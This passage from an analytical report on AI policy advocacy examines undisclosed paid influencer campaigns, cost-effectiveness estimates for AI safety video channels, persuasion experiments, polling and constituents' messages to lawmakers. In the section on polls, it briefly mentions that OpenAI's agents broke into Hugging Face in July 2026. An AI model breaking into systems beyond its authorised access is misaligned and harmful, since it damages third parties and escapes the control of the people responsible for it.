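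Many of those viewers would distrust an industry lobbyist. In an experiment by Chmel and colleagues, mostly apolitical creators seemed to persuade people more with each political video, which suggests that the choice of creator was shrewd. The script also disguised a lobbying message as something the creator had happened to learn. Labelling the video as an advertisement would have weakened that impression but not removed it, because viewers still would not have known who wrote the script.

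Lorenz's information came from an employee of SM4, a marketing agency, and from several popular creators who had received offers. Their accounts are strong evidence that agencies made the offers, but weaker evidence of how many people saw the message, because creators can turn an offer down or rewrite a script.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, also denied funding them. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project, named both companies as funders in its headline, without distinguishing them from their leaders. The known donations fit the denials better. Brockman gave his own money, and the donor connected to Palantir is Joe Lonsdale, one of its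 founders.

Brockman's money may have helped pay the creators, and the denials don't rule this out. Leading the Future pools its donations and passed some of the money to Build American AI, but nobody can trace a particular dollar from Brockman to a TikTok offer. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published in June, says that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future and can't see into its operations. Staff had demanded an explanation at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

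### Following the links

WIRED relied on people who were willing to talk, whereas Philip Dowdell examined the links that creators shared. Dowdell works for The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that wants more safety and transparency from AI companies, so the organisation has a position on AI policy. It published the findings in November 2026 as *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in its own outlet, Model Republic, and put the underlying data online so readers can check it.

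Creators often shorten web addresses with a service such as Bitly. Dowdell found posts on X whose shortened links sent people to an address at mycreator.studio and then, almost instantly, to the article. The mycreator.studio address included a code for the creator and the campaign, so whoever ran the site could count the clicks each creator brought in.

Dowdell connected mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. In 2021, mycreator.studio was already handling links from exc.to, a domain that WIRED identified in 2022 as one the firm used. Many mycreator.studio links also lead to pages whose web addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. The day after The Midas Project contacted the firm, creators' new links began passing through a different domain, according to Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while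 attacking AI critics*. The timing suggests that Urban Legend was involved with the links. The firm declined to comment.

WIRED had also reported that Urban Legend paid creators for each click or action. Dowdell found matching contract terms in an archived copy of the firm's web app from December 2023. Under these terms, creators earn fees for "conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. One creator who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend.

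Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links of this kind. Most had nothing to do with AI, but more than 80 creators on X had promoted AI-related pages. Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI campaigns, treating each page as a separate campaign. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor.

Some claims about this network have much better support than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
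| Creators shared links with tracking codes | The links themselves | Direct |
| Urban Legend ran the tracking | The older domain, the "urban_legend" tags and the sudden change of domain | Strong |
| Creators earned money from the AI posts | Contract terms, WIRED's earlier reporting and one creator's invitation | Likely, but without payment records |
| Build American AI was a client | One post labelled as an advertisement that named the group | Good for that campaign only |
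| Innovation Council Action was a client | Campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser | Suggestive |
| Nvidia was a client | Campaigns served its commercial interests | Unproven |

Nvidia makes the chips most AI companies depend on. It stood to gain from campaigns that defended sales of its H200 chip to China, and from others that shared its letter on open AI models and an interview with Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November. But a politician or investor who agreed with Nvidia could have paid for the same posts. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* acknowledges that the Midas Project found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved.

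Other coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Cybernews wrote that a couple of dark-money groups had paid all the influencers. TechRadar wrote that all 80 had promoted chip exports, but many of the campaigns were about something else. A common theme of the campaigns was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration. Brockman's allies had little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI, so several clients with different aims probably used the firm. Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI.

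Someone may also have paid for some of the articles that these unlabelled advertisements linked to. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours of publication.

Paying by the click also gives creators more reason to exaggerate than a flat fee does. A creator paid $5,000 for a video has earned the money once the video is up, whereas a creator on Urban Legend's terms earns more when more people click. Paying by the click requires tracking, which allowed Dowdell to find these campaigns. Flat fees leave no such trail in the links, so investigators are likely to miss more of the campaigns that use them, whichever side is paying.

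### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action is another dark-money group, with closer ties to Donald Trump. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it. In March 2026, Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that the group would back candidates who favoured deregulation and that it had scored lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. The White House had reportedly disliked AI money going to Leading the Future, which supports both Democrats and Republicans.

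Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had called public worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use "hoaxes" on early web pages, which it later took offline.

Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that the group had spent anything on elections, or on Meta or Google ads. A spokesperson insisted that reports of its spending plans were accurate. Both could be true, because a nonprofit of this kind reports its total spending only once a year, to the tax authorities. Payments to a marketing firm for posts about policy might not have shown up in the records Transformer searched.

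The group is also close to David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until early 2026 and still advises him. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) reported in November that a company filing in Utah listed three directors, two of whom are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm Sacks founded. The filing does not show who funds the group.

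### Matching posts and fake accounts

Sometimes investigators have only the wording of posts as evidence. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Republican Representative Brian Mast that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries. Several wrote that it would "strip" Trump of his authority, and some blamed Democrats, although every sponsor was a Republican. Two posts had a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI", a mistake that suggests the writers copied from a common source.

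Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* reported that some of these influencers had apparently joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post. It also said that it could not prove anyone had paid for these posts, and that like-minded people might have passed around the same talking points. Mast accused the influencers of taking money to repeat Nvidia's arguments, but the Daily Caller News Foundation noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Sacks shared one of the influencers' posts with the comment "Correct."

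A shared typo is weaker evidence of payment than Urban Legend's tracking links. It suggests that two people copied the same text, but people also copy text from group chats and newsletters without being paid.

Fake accounts are a separate problem from undisclosed payment because they also deceive readers about who is speaking. Urban Legend's creators are real people with real followers, and they might agree with what they post even when they hide that they are paid. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also from November 2026, traces thousands of pro-Nvidia posts to a foreign influence network.

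### The case against AI safety campaigns

Many people oppose AI safety campaigns in their own names. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, has one of the largest audiences among them. He calls his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex", adapting President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex in which arms makers and the armed forces both gained from high military spending. Sacks alleges that wealthy donors have built a network of researchers, nonprofits and advocates who depend on public fear of AI for their funding and influence.

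The federal government has taken up a similar theme. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Many early donors to AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Sacks is right that the donors are wealthy, as their long record of funding elite institutions shows. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic barred its donations from being used in elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the wider network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). A rich AI company could also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. Public First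 Action nonetheless presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech".

These facts are a good reason to ask who paid for a warning, but they do not show that the warning is wrong. The charge also applies to the people making it, since Sacks's colleagues help direct a group whose donors are unknown. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had about $31 million in the bank by July 2026 and that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising.

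A more substantive argument is that American rules mostly bind American companies, so if the rules slow them down, Chinese companies may catch up, and China's government could gain economic and military power. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told the Los Angeles Times that the group supports consumer protection, but "without ceding America’s technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers."

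The strength of this objection depends on how much a rule would slow developers down. It is serious against a ban on superintelligence that China did not join, which is why supporters of a ban also want an international agreement. It is much weaker against a law like the Utah bill, because writing a safety plan and reporting incidents takes little of a large developer's time.

People who agree about the threat from China disagree about what to do. The influencers who defended the H200 sales claimed Trump was making sure American chips, not Chinese ones, would dominate the market. Mast wanted Congress to be able to stop such sales because the chips could help an adversary. Huang opposed Mast's bill, arguing that the Commerce Department already controlled exports and one authority was enough.

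The industry's other main argument is the one Schruers made about the cost of conflicting state laws. If a company cannot build a different product for each state, the strictest state may set the rules for everyone. AI companies fear this would lead to overregulation.

That is a reasonable case for one standard, but it doesn't establish how strict the standard should be. Butler's proposal to match the strongest state protections would also give companies a single standard. Build American AI asks for a national standard too, but according to Transformer, neither it nor its affiliates had set out in detail what one should contain as of March 2026. They had already supported efforts to overturn the state laws.

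## Whether videos hold attention and change minds

Platforms record how long people watch a video, but finding out whether it changed anyone's mind takes a survey and usually an experiment. As a result, the people who fund AI videos know far more about how well the videos hold attention than about whether they persuade viewers.

### The price of a minute

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to calculate how much attention AI safety channels get for their money. Both had a stake in the answer, since they help fund videos through Manifund and were considering a fellowship for creators at Mox. They measured attention in viewer-minutes (one person watching for one minute), so an hour-long interview that one person finishes counts as much as a one-minute clip that 60 people finish.

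Some minutes matter more to a donor than others, so the full formula includes three weights:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more money or influence. Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the US president might score as much as a billion. Fidelity is how well a video conveys its message, and how important that message is, relative to the average video by Robert Miles. Someone who values one minute of Miles as much as two minutes of another video should give the other video 0.5. Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the donor wants people to hear. The formula isn't specific to AI safety, so a donor to Leading the Future could apply it to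 the same channels, and would probably give most of them negative scores.

To score Miles's channel, for example, Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that people watched a third of it on average, which gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He put the cost at $1 million (ten years of work at $100,000 a year), which works out to about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 because essentially everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first, and a few said the videos had helped bring them into the field. Multiplying these by fidelity, which is 1 by definition, and alignment, which he also set at 1, gives a score of about 380.

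The analysis puts good AI safety channels at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and compares this with other ways to buy attention:

| What a dollar pays for | Viewer-minutes | With quality weights |
|---|---|---|
| People to watch, at the world's average wage | 10 | |
| Promotion of an existing video on YouTube | 8 | |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 24 |
| Miles's channel, on the first estimate | 32 | 380 |
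| Good AI safety channels in general | | 150–300 |

The comparison favors the channels because their scores include the quality weights and most of the advertising figures do not. Without the weights, Miles's channel outperforms YouTube advertising by about four to one instead of more than forty to one. But the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement.

A successful video can reach people cheaply. The AI in Context video about *AI 2027* cost about $126,000, including staff time, or about 1.4 cents for each of its 8.9 million views. By comparison, YouTube charges about three cents to show someone roughly 15 seconds of a video. But if the video had drawn only 50,000 views, the most the team expected, each would have cost more than $2.50. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the same analysis, a team member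 warned that their next videos would probably do less well. A funder who looks only at channels that have already succeeded will expect too much from the next one.

### How easily the ranking changes

Miles disputed the estimate for his own channel. He wrote in the comments that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. On those figures, he produced about 155 viewer-minutes per dollar, five times the first estimate. He also wanted to count the AI videos he had made with Computerphile, a computer science channel. Including them brings the total to about 144 million minutes and the rate to almost 480 per dollar, but that rate leaves out whatever Computerphile spent.

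Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to cover the years Miles had worked without pay. The right cost to use depends on the decision being made. A donor mainly needs to know how much Miles gets done with a grant, while someone thinking of copying his career should also count the salary they would give up.

The biggest correction came from Michael Trazzi, who posts interview clips about AI on TikTok. Abramovitch and Chen had credited him with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389. They had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold and put his costs at $24,000, while he put them at $8,000. Abramovitch insisted on including the weeks Trazzi had worked before he got a grant, which raised the costs to $26,000 and lowered Trazzi's figure to 160, still about nine times the original.

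They disagreed just as much about quality. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1 because he thought people on TikTok were a less valuable audience and short clips conveyed the message badly. Trazzi first gave them a weight of 2, then halved it after another commenter objected. So 160 minutes count as 16 under Abramovitch's weight and 160 under Trazzi's revised weight.

The data had other problems. The analysis counted 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but these belonged to the institute's whole YouTube channel, and Trazzi estimated that the podcast itself had about one million. He also doubted that people watch a third of a typical podcast, since they watched only 12% of his own most popular ones. Some podcasters also pay YouTube to promote their episodes. If most of a podcast's views come from paid promotion, its score mainly reflects the price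 of YouTube advertising.

Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Abramovitch and Chen had concluded that short videos were not among the most cost-effective, but that conclusion depended on their choice to count minutes rather than views, as well as on their data.

This reflects a disagreement about how much the later minutes of a video are worth. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, even though the hour-long viewing produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch said he would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to the 100 million. He doubted that anyone acts on a video lasting less than a minute.

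Advertising prices give his side some support. Drew Spartz, whose channel did well in the ranking, said that advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. A 20-minute video is about 27 times as long as a 45-second clip, so these prices are consistent with advertisers valuing a minute of either about equally. But advertisers want sales, and a clip that doesn't lead to any might still introduce someone to an idea.

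### Watching without believing

A viewer-minute counts the same whether the viewer ends up alarmed, bored or amused. The fidelity weight comes closest to measuring belief, but it reflects how well the evaluator thinks a video explains something, with no input from viewers. Abramovitch accepts that donors really want outcomes like career changes, protests and letters to the government, but he uses viewer-minutes as a rough substitute because he can count them.

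Watch time could be a badly misleading measure of persuasion if the people who watch longest already agree. One commenter suspected this was true of long AI podcasts, whose listeners may simply enjoy keeping up with the subject. He would rather 20 million people saw 25 seconds of an interview than that 500,000 watched half an hour, even though the longer viewing would add up to almost twice as many minutes.

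Figures for individual clips don't show whether videos change minds either. Trazzi's most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views. About 15% of viewers watched to the end, and 11,000 people (under 1%) began following his account. Following an account is a better sign of interest than viewing a clip, but people also follow accounts they argue with.

To find out whether videos change minds, researchers need to compare people who watched with similar people who did not. Two large experiments on creators have done this, though neither was about AI.

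### Four months of following creators

The experiment by Chmel and colleagues took place between August and December 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The researchers recommended five new creators to most of the 4,716 participants, using an algorithm to match creators to each person's tastes. The creators came from three pools of 20:

- **Mostly political:** progressive-minded creators who covered news and politics, often with a partisan slant.
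- **Mostly apolitical:** creators who usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or history, and occasionally explained a policy issue from a progressive point of view.
- **Non-political:** creators who almost never touched politics. They served as a placebo, so that the researchers could separate the effect of political content from the effect of spending more time on social media.

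Some participants followed nobody new. Part of this group received progressive messages by text and email every two weeks, and the rest, the control group, received nothing.

People watched the recommended creators much more when they were paid to. Some participants received only the recommendations, some also got a dollar for each creator they followed, and some could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the creators' videos. The quizzes covered non-political details so that they would not teach politics themselves. Participants who were offered quizzes watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group did, and they watched far more in weeks when a quiz was open. Recommendations alone had only about 30% as much effect on viewing.

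The main results concern only people in the quiz groups, so they show what happens when people watch but give little evidence of how many would have watched unpaid. Each quiz group was also much smaller than the full sample, with one in every 13 participants, or about 360 people. Roughly a fifth of participants had dropped out by the survey just before the election.

| Result | Mostly apolitical creators | Mostly political creators |
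|---|---|---|
| Share of their videos that were political | 20% | 77% |
| Shift to the left before the election, compared with the placebo group | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Shift to the left before the election, compared with the control group | 0.05* | 0.03* |
| Shift to the left in January, compared with the placebo group | −0.01* | 0.00* |
| Increase in the share giving to a liberal cause in January, compared with the control group | 13 points | 8 points |

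*Too small to distinguish from zero. Shifts are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.*

A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. That is modest, but Chmel and colleagues think it exceeds the usual effect of campaign outreach or partisan television.

Much of the difference came from the placebo group moving to the right. The researchers suspect that spending more time on social media that autumn made their fairly liberal participants a little more conservative, and that following progressive creators offset this. The views of those who followed progressive creators had barely shifted compared with those of people who hadn't changed their viewing habits. The creators may have done more to keep their followers from moving right than to move them left.

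The differences in policy views had disappeared by January. However, the researchers let participants choose a nonprofit to receive $100, and carried out 50 of these choices, selected at random. In the control group, 61% chose a liberal cause, and the figure was 13 points higher among people who had followed mostly apolitical creators. This suggests that some of the effect lasted. But the figure was also about six points higher in the placebo group, and about five points higher among people who had received only texts and emails, so progressive videos probably don't explain the whole difference.

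People also learned about politics. Before the election, the control group correctly answered 43% of the researchers' questions about current affairs, and those who followed mostly political creators scored 19 percentage points higher. The gain was about half as large for those who followed mostly apolitical creators. Followers of the political creators also became several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris.

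The mostly apolitical creators seemed to persuade more with each political video. Trust could explain this, since the effects were strongest among participants who trusted the creators and felt connected to them. But the researchers assigned participants to creators and did not vary how many political videos each creator made. The two pools contained different creators with different styles.

The mostly apolitical creators were also fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten fact-checked videos each over a year. An AI campaign that buys a single video from a similar creator might get a weaker result. Some of the study's authors managed the initiative, so they had a stake in its success, though they could not see the data.

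### Four minutes on a copy of TikTok

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, tested much briefer exposure. They built a working copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by creators who portray China favourably, others included real videos from Chinese state media, and the rest had only unrelated videos. Four-fifths of participants could skip videos, as on TikTok, while the others had to watch whatever came up.

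The pro-China videos held attention better than popular entertainment videos did. Participants who could skip watched 28% of the average video by a pro-China creator and 27% of the average state media video, but only 20% of the average video from popular entertainment accounts. Participants under 30 watched only 19% of the average video by a pro-China creator. All participants knew that they were in a study and might see Chinese government content, which could have made them more curious than they would be outside the study.

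People watched pro-China videos by creators and by state media for about the same length of time, but the two had opposite effects on opinion. Each extra minute of creators' videos raised opinion of China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05. The creators' videos also improved opinions of China's economy, culture and political system. People who saw state media reported more anger. State media's negative effect on opinion was statistically clear only among people who could skip videos, but the group that had to watch was much smaller and showed a drop of similar size.

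The creators' videos may have been more persuasive partly because viewers trusted independent creators and distrusted a government, but the videos also differed in content. The creators' most persuasive videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. Some of the least persuasive from state media showed China's foreign ministry criticising the United States. Incerti and colleagues do not know how much of the difference came from who made the videos and how much from what they showed, or whether any of the effects lasted beyond the survey that followed.

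### What carries over to AI

Both experiments suggest that a creator can change opinions on a subject the audience did not come for. That supports both ControlAI's decision to sponsor a science show and Build American AI's decision to approach lifestyle creators. If viewers would react to an AI company as they did to Chinese state media, an industry group also has a reason to keep its name off a video. But neither experiment compared the same video with and without a sponsor's name, so it remains uncertain how much disclosing payment would weaken a video's effect.

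Most AI campaigns show each viewer much less content than Chmel and colleagues did. Their participants watched dozens of videos by five creators over four months, whereas many people who saw the sponsored SciShow episode will have seen nothing else from ControlAI. The Frame Fellowship comes closer to what the researchers tested because it requires fellows to devote most of their output to AI for eight weeks. The Future of Life Institute also comes closer because it prefers creators who will keep returning to the subject.

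People may also be easier to persuade about AI than about a presidential election. Most voters in 2024 had known for years what they thought of the parties, but many have never considered whether an AI company should have to publish a safety plan. Opinions that form quickly can change quickly, though, and viewers who hear one side's case may soon hear the other's.

The messages also differ in tone. The most successful pro-China videos were cheerful, which makes them more like Build American AI's early posts about American innovation than like warnings about extinction or the group's later script about the Chinese threat. Incerti and colleagues did not test frightening messages about a new technology, so their results don't show that fear fails. Answering that question requires studies of AI warnings themselves.

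### Experiments on AI warnings

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in which they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

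The result in their title suggests that people can worry more about one danger from AI without worrying less about another. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, so a campaign about extinction starts from a lower level of concern.

These results apply to individuals who read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Settling that dispute would require evidence about institutions, such as which subjects legislatures hold hearings on and which research gets grants.

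A headline can also raise concern without making people willing to act. In the Social Change Lab trial, which measured willingness to act, messages about extinction did far worse than messages about jobs or the environment. Together, the two studies suggest that a campaign can make people worry more about extinction and still struggle to mobilise them.

Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of extinction risk mostly through newspapers and magazines, gave much more encouraging results. On average, 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI threatens humanity's existence after reading an article or watching a video, counting only changes that persisted. The group's founder reported this in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, combined it with estimates of how many people saw the group's work, and concluded that the group had persuaded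 about 1.8 million people.

The 22% figure is plausible for people who read an article because a survey asked them to, although some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 1.8 million figure is much less reliable because it relies mainly on newspapers' circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article. The founder acknowledged that the estimate of views might be high.

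It is still unclear how long the effects of videos about AI last. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, differences in policy views faded within about two months of the election, even though people had been watching for four months. If the effects of videos about AI fade at a similar rate, a campaign that releases one in spring to influence a November election will probably need to follow it with others. For a video that asks viewers to write to a lawmaker that evening, the effect needs to last only a few minutes.

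### What polls can show

By late 2026, Americans were wary of AI on almost any measure. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The surveys worded their questions differently, so a single loaded question is unlikely to explain the result.

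Opinion about extinction is harder to measure. In a Quinnipiac poll from September that Our World in Data cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet the Seismic Foundation found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. Both findings can be right, because people asked about one danger alone don't have to weigh it against others. In a ranking they do, and many who are somewhat concerned about extinction are more concerned about their jobs. A campaign that wants to claim broad support will prefer questions about a single danger, but rankings are a better guide to what people might act on.

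Poll results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters polled by YouGov agreed with the statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The difference in timing may explain part of the gap.

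The YouGov poll also shows that agreement was high before most of the current video campaigns began. ControlAI's published results start in December 2024, and the Frame Fellowship opened in 2026. The 2023 statement was widely publicized, so advocates may have contributed to that early agreement, though not through sponsored YouTube videos.

Any increase in concern after the campaigns could have come from any of several other changes over the same period. People began to use AI products at work and saw what they could do, and some feared for their jobs or lost them. Residents objected to data centres near their homes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September, Jacob Coxon's resignation dominated the news.

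Campaigns also respond to public concern. The Future of Life Institute expanded its work with creators partly because discontent with AI companies was already spreading. Concern and campaigning would then rise together even if the videos had no effect.

By a rough calculation, one video could move a national poll by only a fraction of a percentage point. If all 8.9 million views of the AI in Context video came from different American adults, those viewers would make up about 3% of the adult population. If the video shifted opinion among them by six percentage points, about as much as the larger effects in Chmel and colleagues' experiment, the national figure would change by about 0.2 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would not detect this. Many videos over several years could add up to more, particularly if viewers talk to their friends, but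 polls would still not show how much of the change came from videos.

The same caution applies to the industry's campaigns. Public opinion is against them, but that doesn't prove their videos failed, because people might have been even more hostile without them. Either side could learn more by promoting its videos in randomly chosen towns and then surveying people both there and in the other towns.

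## Whether constituents' messages change what legislators do

A video can change a viewer's mind without any legislator finding out. Many campaigns therefore send viewers to a contact tool, a web page that finds their representatives and helps them write a message. Field experiments suggest that even a few messages can change how state legislators vote. There is much less evidence about Congress or about issues as contested as AI.

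### From a video to an inbox

A viewer clicks a link under the video and enters an address or postcode, and the tool looks up their representatives. It then shows a message the campaign has written, which the viewer can usually edit before sending. The Center for AI Safety's tool, *Take Action on AI*, takes two steps and finds both federal and state representatives. ModernAction, a contact tool for many causes, prompts people to add a reason from their own lives, such as a child's school closing because of wildfire smoke.

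Miotti and colleagues, writing for ControlAI, report that the group has 180,000 email subscribers and that 30,000 supporters have used its tool to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages, mostly in the United States. That is about seven messages per person, but some people probably wrote to a representative and two senators at once, so the number of separate times people wrote may be much smaller. About 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks for the campaign.

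When ControlAI emails its subscribers asking them to contact a lawmaker, about 2% do. An appeal to the whole list therefore gets about 3,600 people to act. If they were all Americans and spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have about eight.

Miotti and colleagues think they could reach two million supporters within a year on an annual budget of $50 million. At the same 2% action rate, each appeal would produce 40,000 messages to the House, or about 92 per district. They assume the rate will not fall tenfold as the list grows, but it could still fall a lot, because the people who join a campaign early tend to be the keenest. At 0.5%, each district would get about 23 messages.

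The wording of an appeal also affects how many people act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a healthcare reform group. Of those who received a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 8.9% when the email mentioned their past contact with the group and 11% when it quoted their own words from an earlier survey. Signing a pledge takes less effort than writing to a lawmaker. ControlAI may also know little about subscribers who arrived from a video, but it could ask them why they are worried about AI and use their answers in later appeals.

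Frightening people may make them less likely to act. Magee also describes two experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about threats to the recipients' food or health made them more concerned, but the food warning reduced petition signatures by 15% and the health warning by 13%. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures, while describing the harm from pollution reduced them.

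This is a problem for campaigns about extinction, which ask people to imagine losing everything. In Social Change Lab's trial, messages about extinction also did little to make people willing to act. The climate results suggest that an appeal should spend more time on what a law could achieve, but they don't mean that ControlAI should stop mentioning extinction. A 15% drop would take its action rate from 2% to 1.7%, and a video that reached twice as many people would more than make up for that.

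### What happens to the mail

A member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The number may now be about 3,000, but the post's author could not trace that figure to a primary source. ControlAI's 92 messages would make up 3% to 9% of a week's mail if they all arrived in the same week. Staff might notice so many messages on one unusual subject, but they would not be overwhelmed.

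Miotti and colleagues plan to concentrate their supporters in a few states, possibly swing states. If all two million lived in 80 districts, each appeal would produce 500 messages per district, which would be hard to miss. But ControlAI would then have to persuade 25,000 people in each district, or about one in every 30 residents, and viewers elsewhere would add little to the pressure.

Offices sort and count the messages, then brief the member. Staff estimate that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. In one survey it cites, 71% of offices said they had the resources to handle their mail. The post suggests that they may cope partly by turning messages into data and engaging less with what each person wrote. So a form email may be counted without anyone considering its argument.

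In surveys, congressional staff consistently rate personal messages above form messages. According to figures quoted by ModernAction, 92% of staff say individualised messages influence undecided lawmakers, while 56% say form letters do. *Writing Your Representatives* draws on a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices. Senior staff in that survey gave the most weight to in-person visits, then to individualised messages, then to lobbyists, and the least to form messages.

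Staff have an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists, so that part of the ranking is weak evidence. They have less reason to exaggerate the difference between a personal letter and a form letter. *Talking to Congress*, a review of research on contacting legislators, suggests that form emails might even do more harm than good. The 2011 survey does not support that, since most staff said form messages had some influence.

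Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, explains why large numbers of emails may not impress legislators. A pile of letters used to show that many people cared enough to write them. Now 10,000 emails cost a campaign about as much as 100, so the number is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. In a survey of state legislators, Cluverius found that the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones. He thinks legislators now rely more on whether they trust the source.

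Giving money is also much more effective than writing a letter for getting a meeting. Magee describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as local donors rather than local constituents. AI companies and wealthy safety donors can both benefit from this, unlike most people who watch a video.

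### Emails to British lawmakers

ControlAI's supporters in Britain have sent more than 10,000 emails. These led directly to about five to ten lawmakers signing its campaign statement, according to an estimate in an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza, a member of a group called Torchbearer Community. That is about 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each lawmaker who signed.

The post discloses that some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, that the two groups work together, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. It does not explain how anyone determined that a lawmaker signed because of an email. Some lawmakers might have signed anyway, and emails might have made others more willing to accept a briefing from ControlAI, so the figure could be too high or too low.

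Older British campaigns show that letters can contribute to a law when many other conditions are favourable. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. Signing commits an MP to very little, but Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. A coalition of more than 100 organisations supported the campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI has sent far fewer emails, and they concern a danger that many MPs had never considered.

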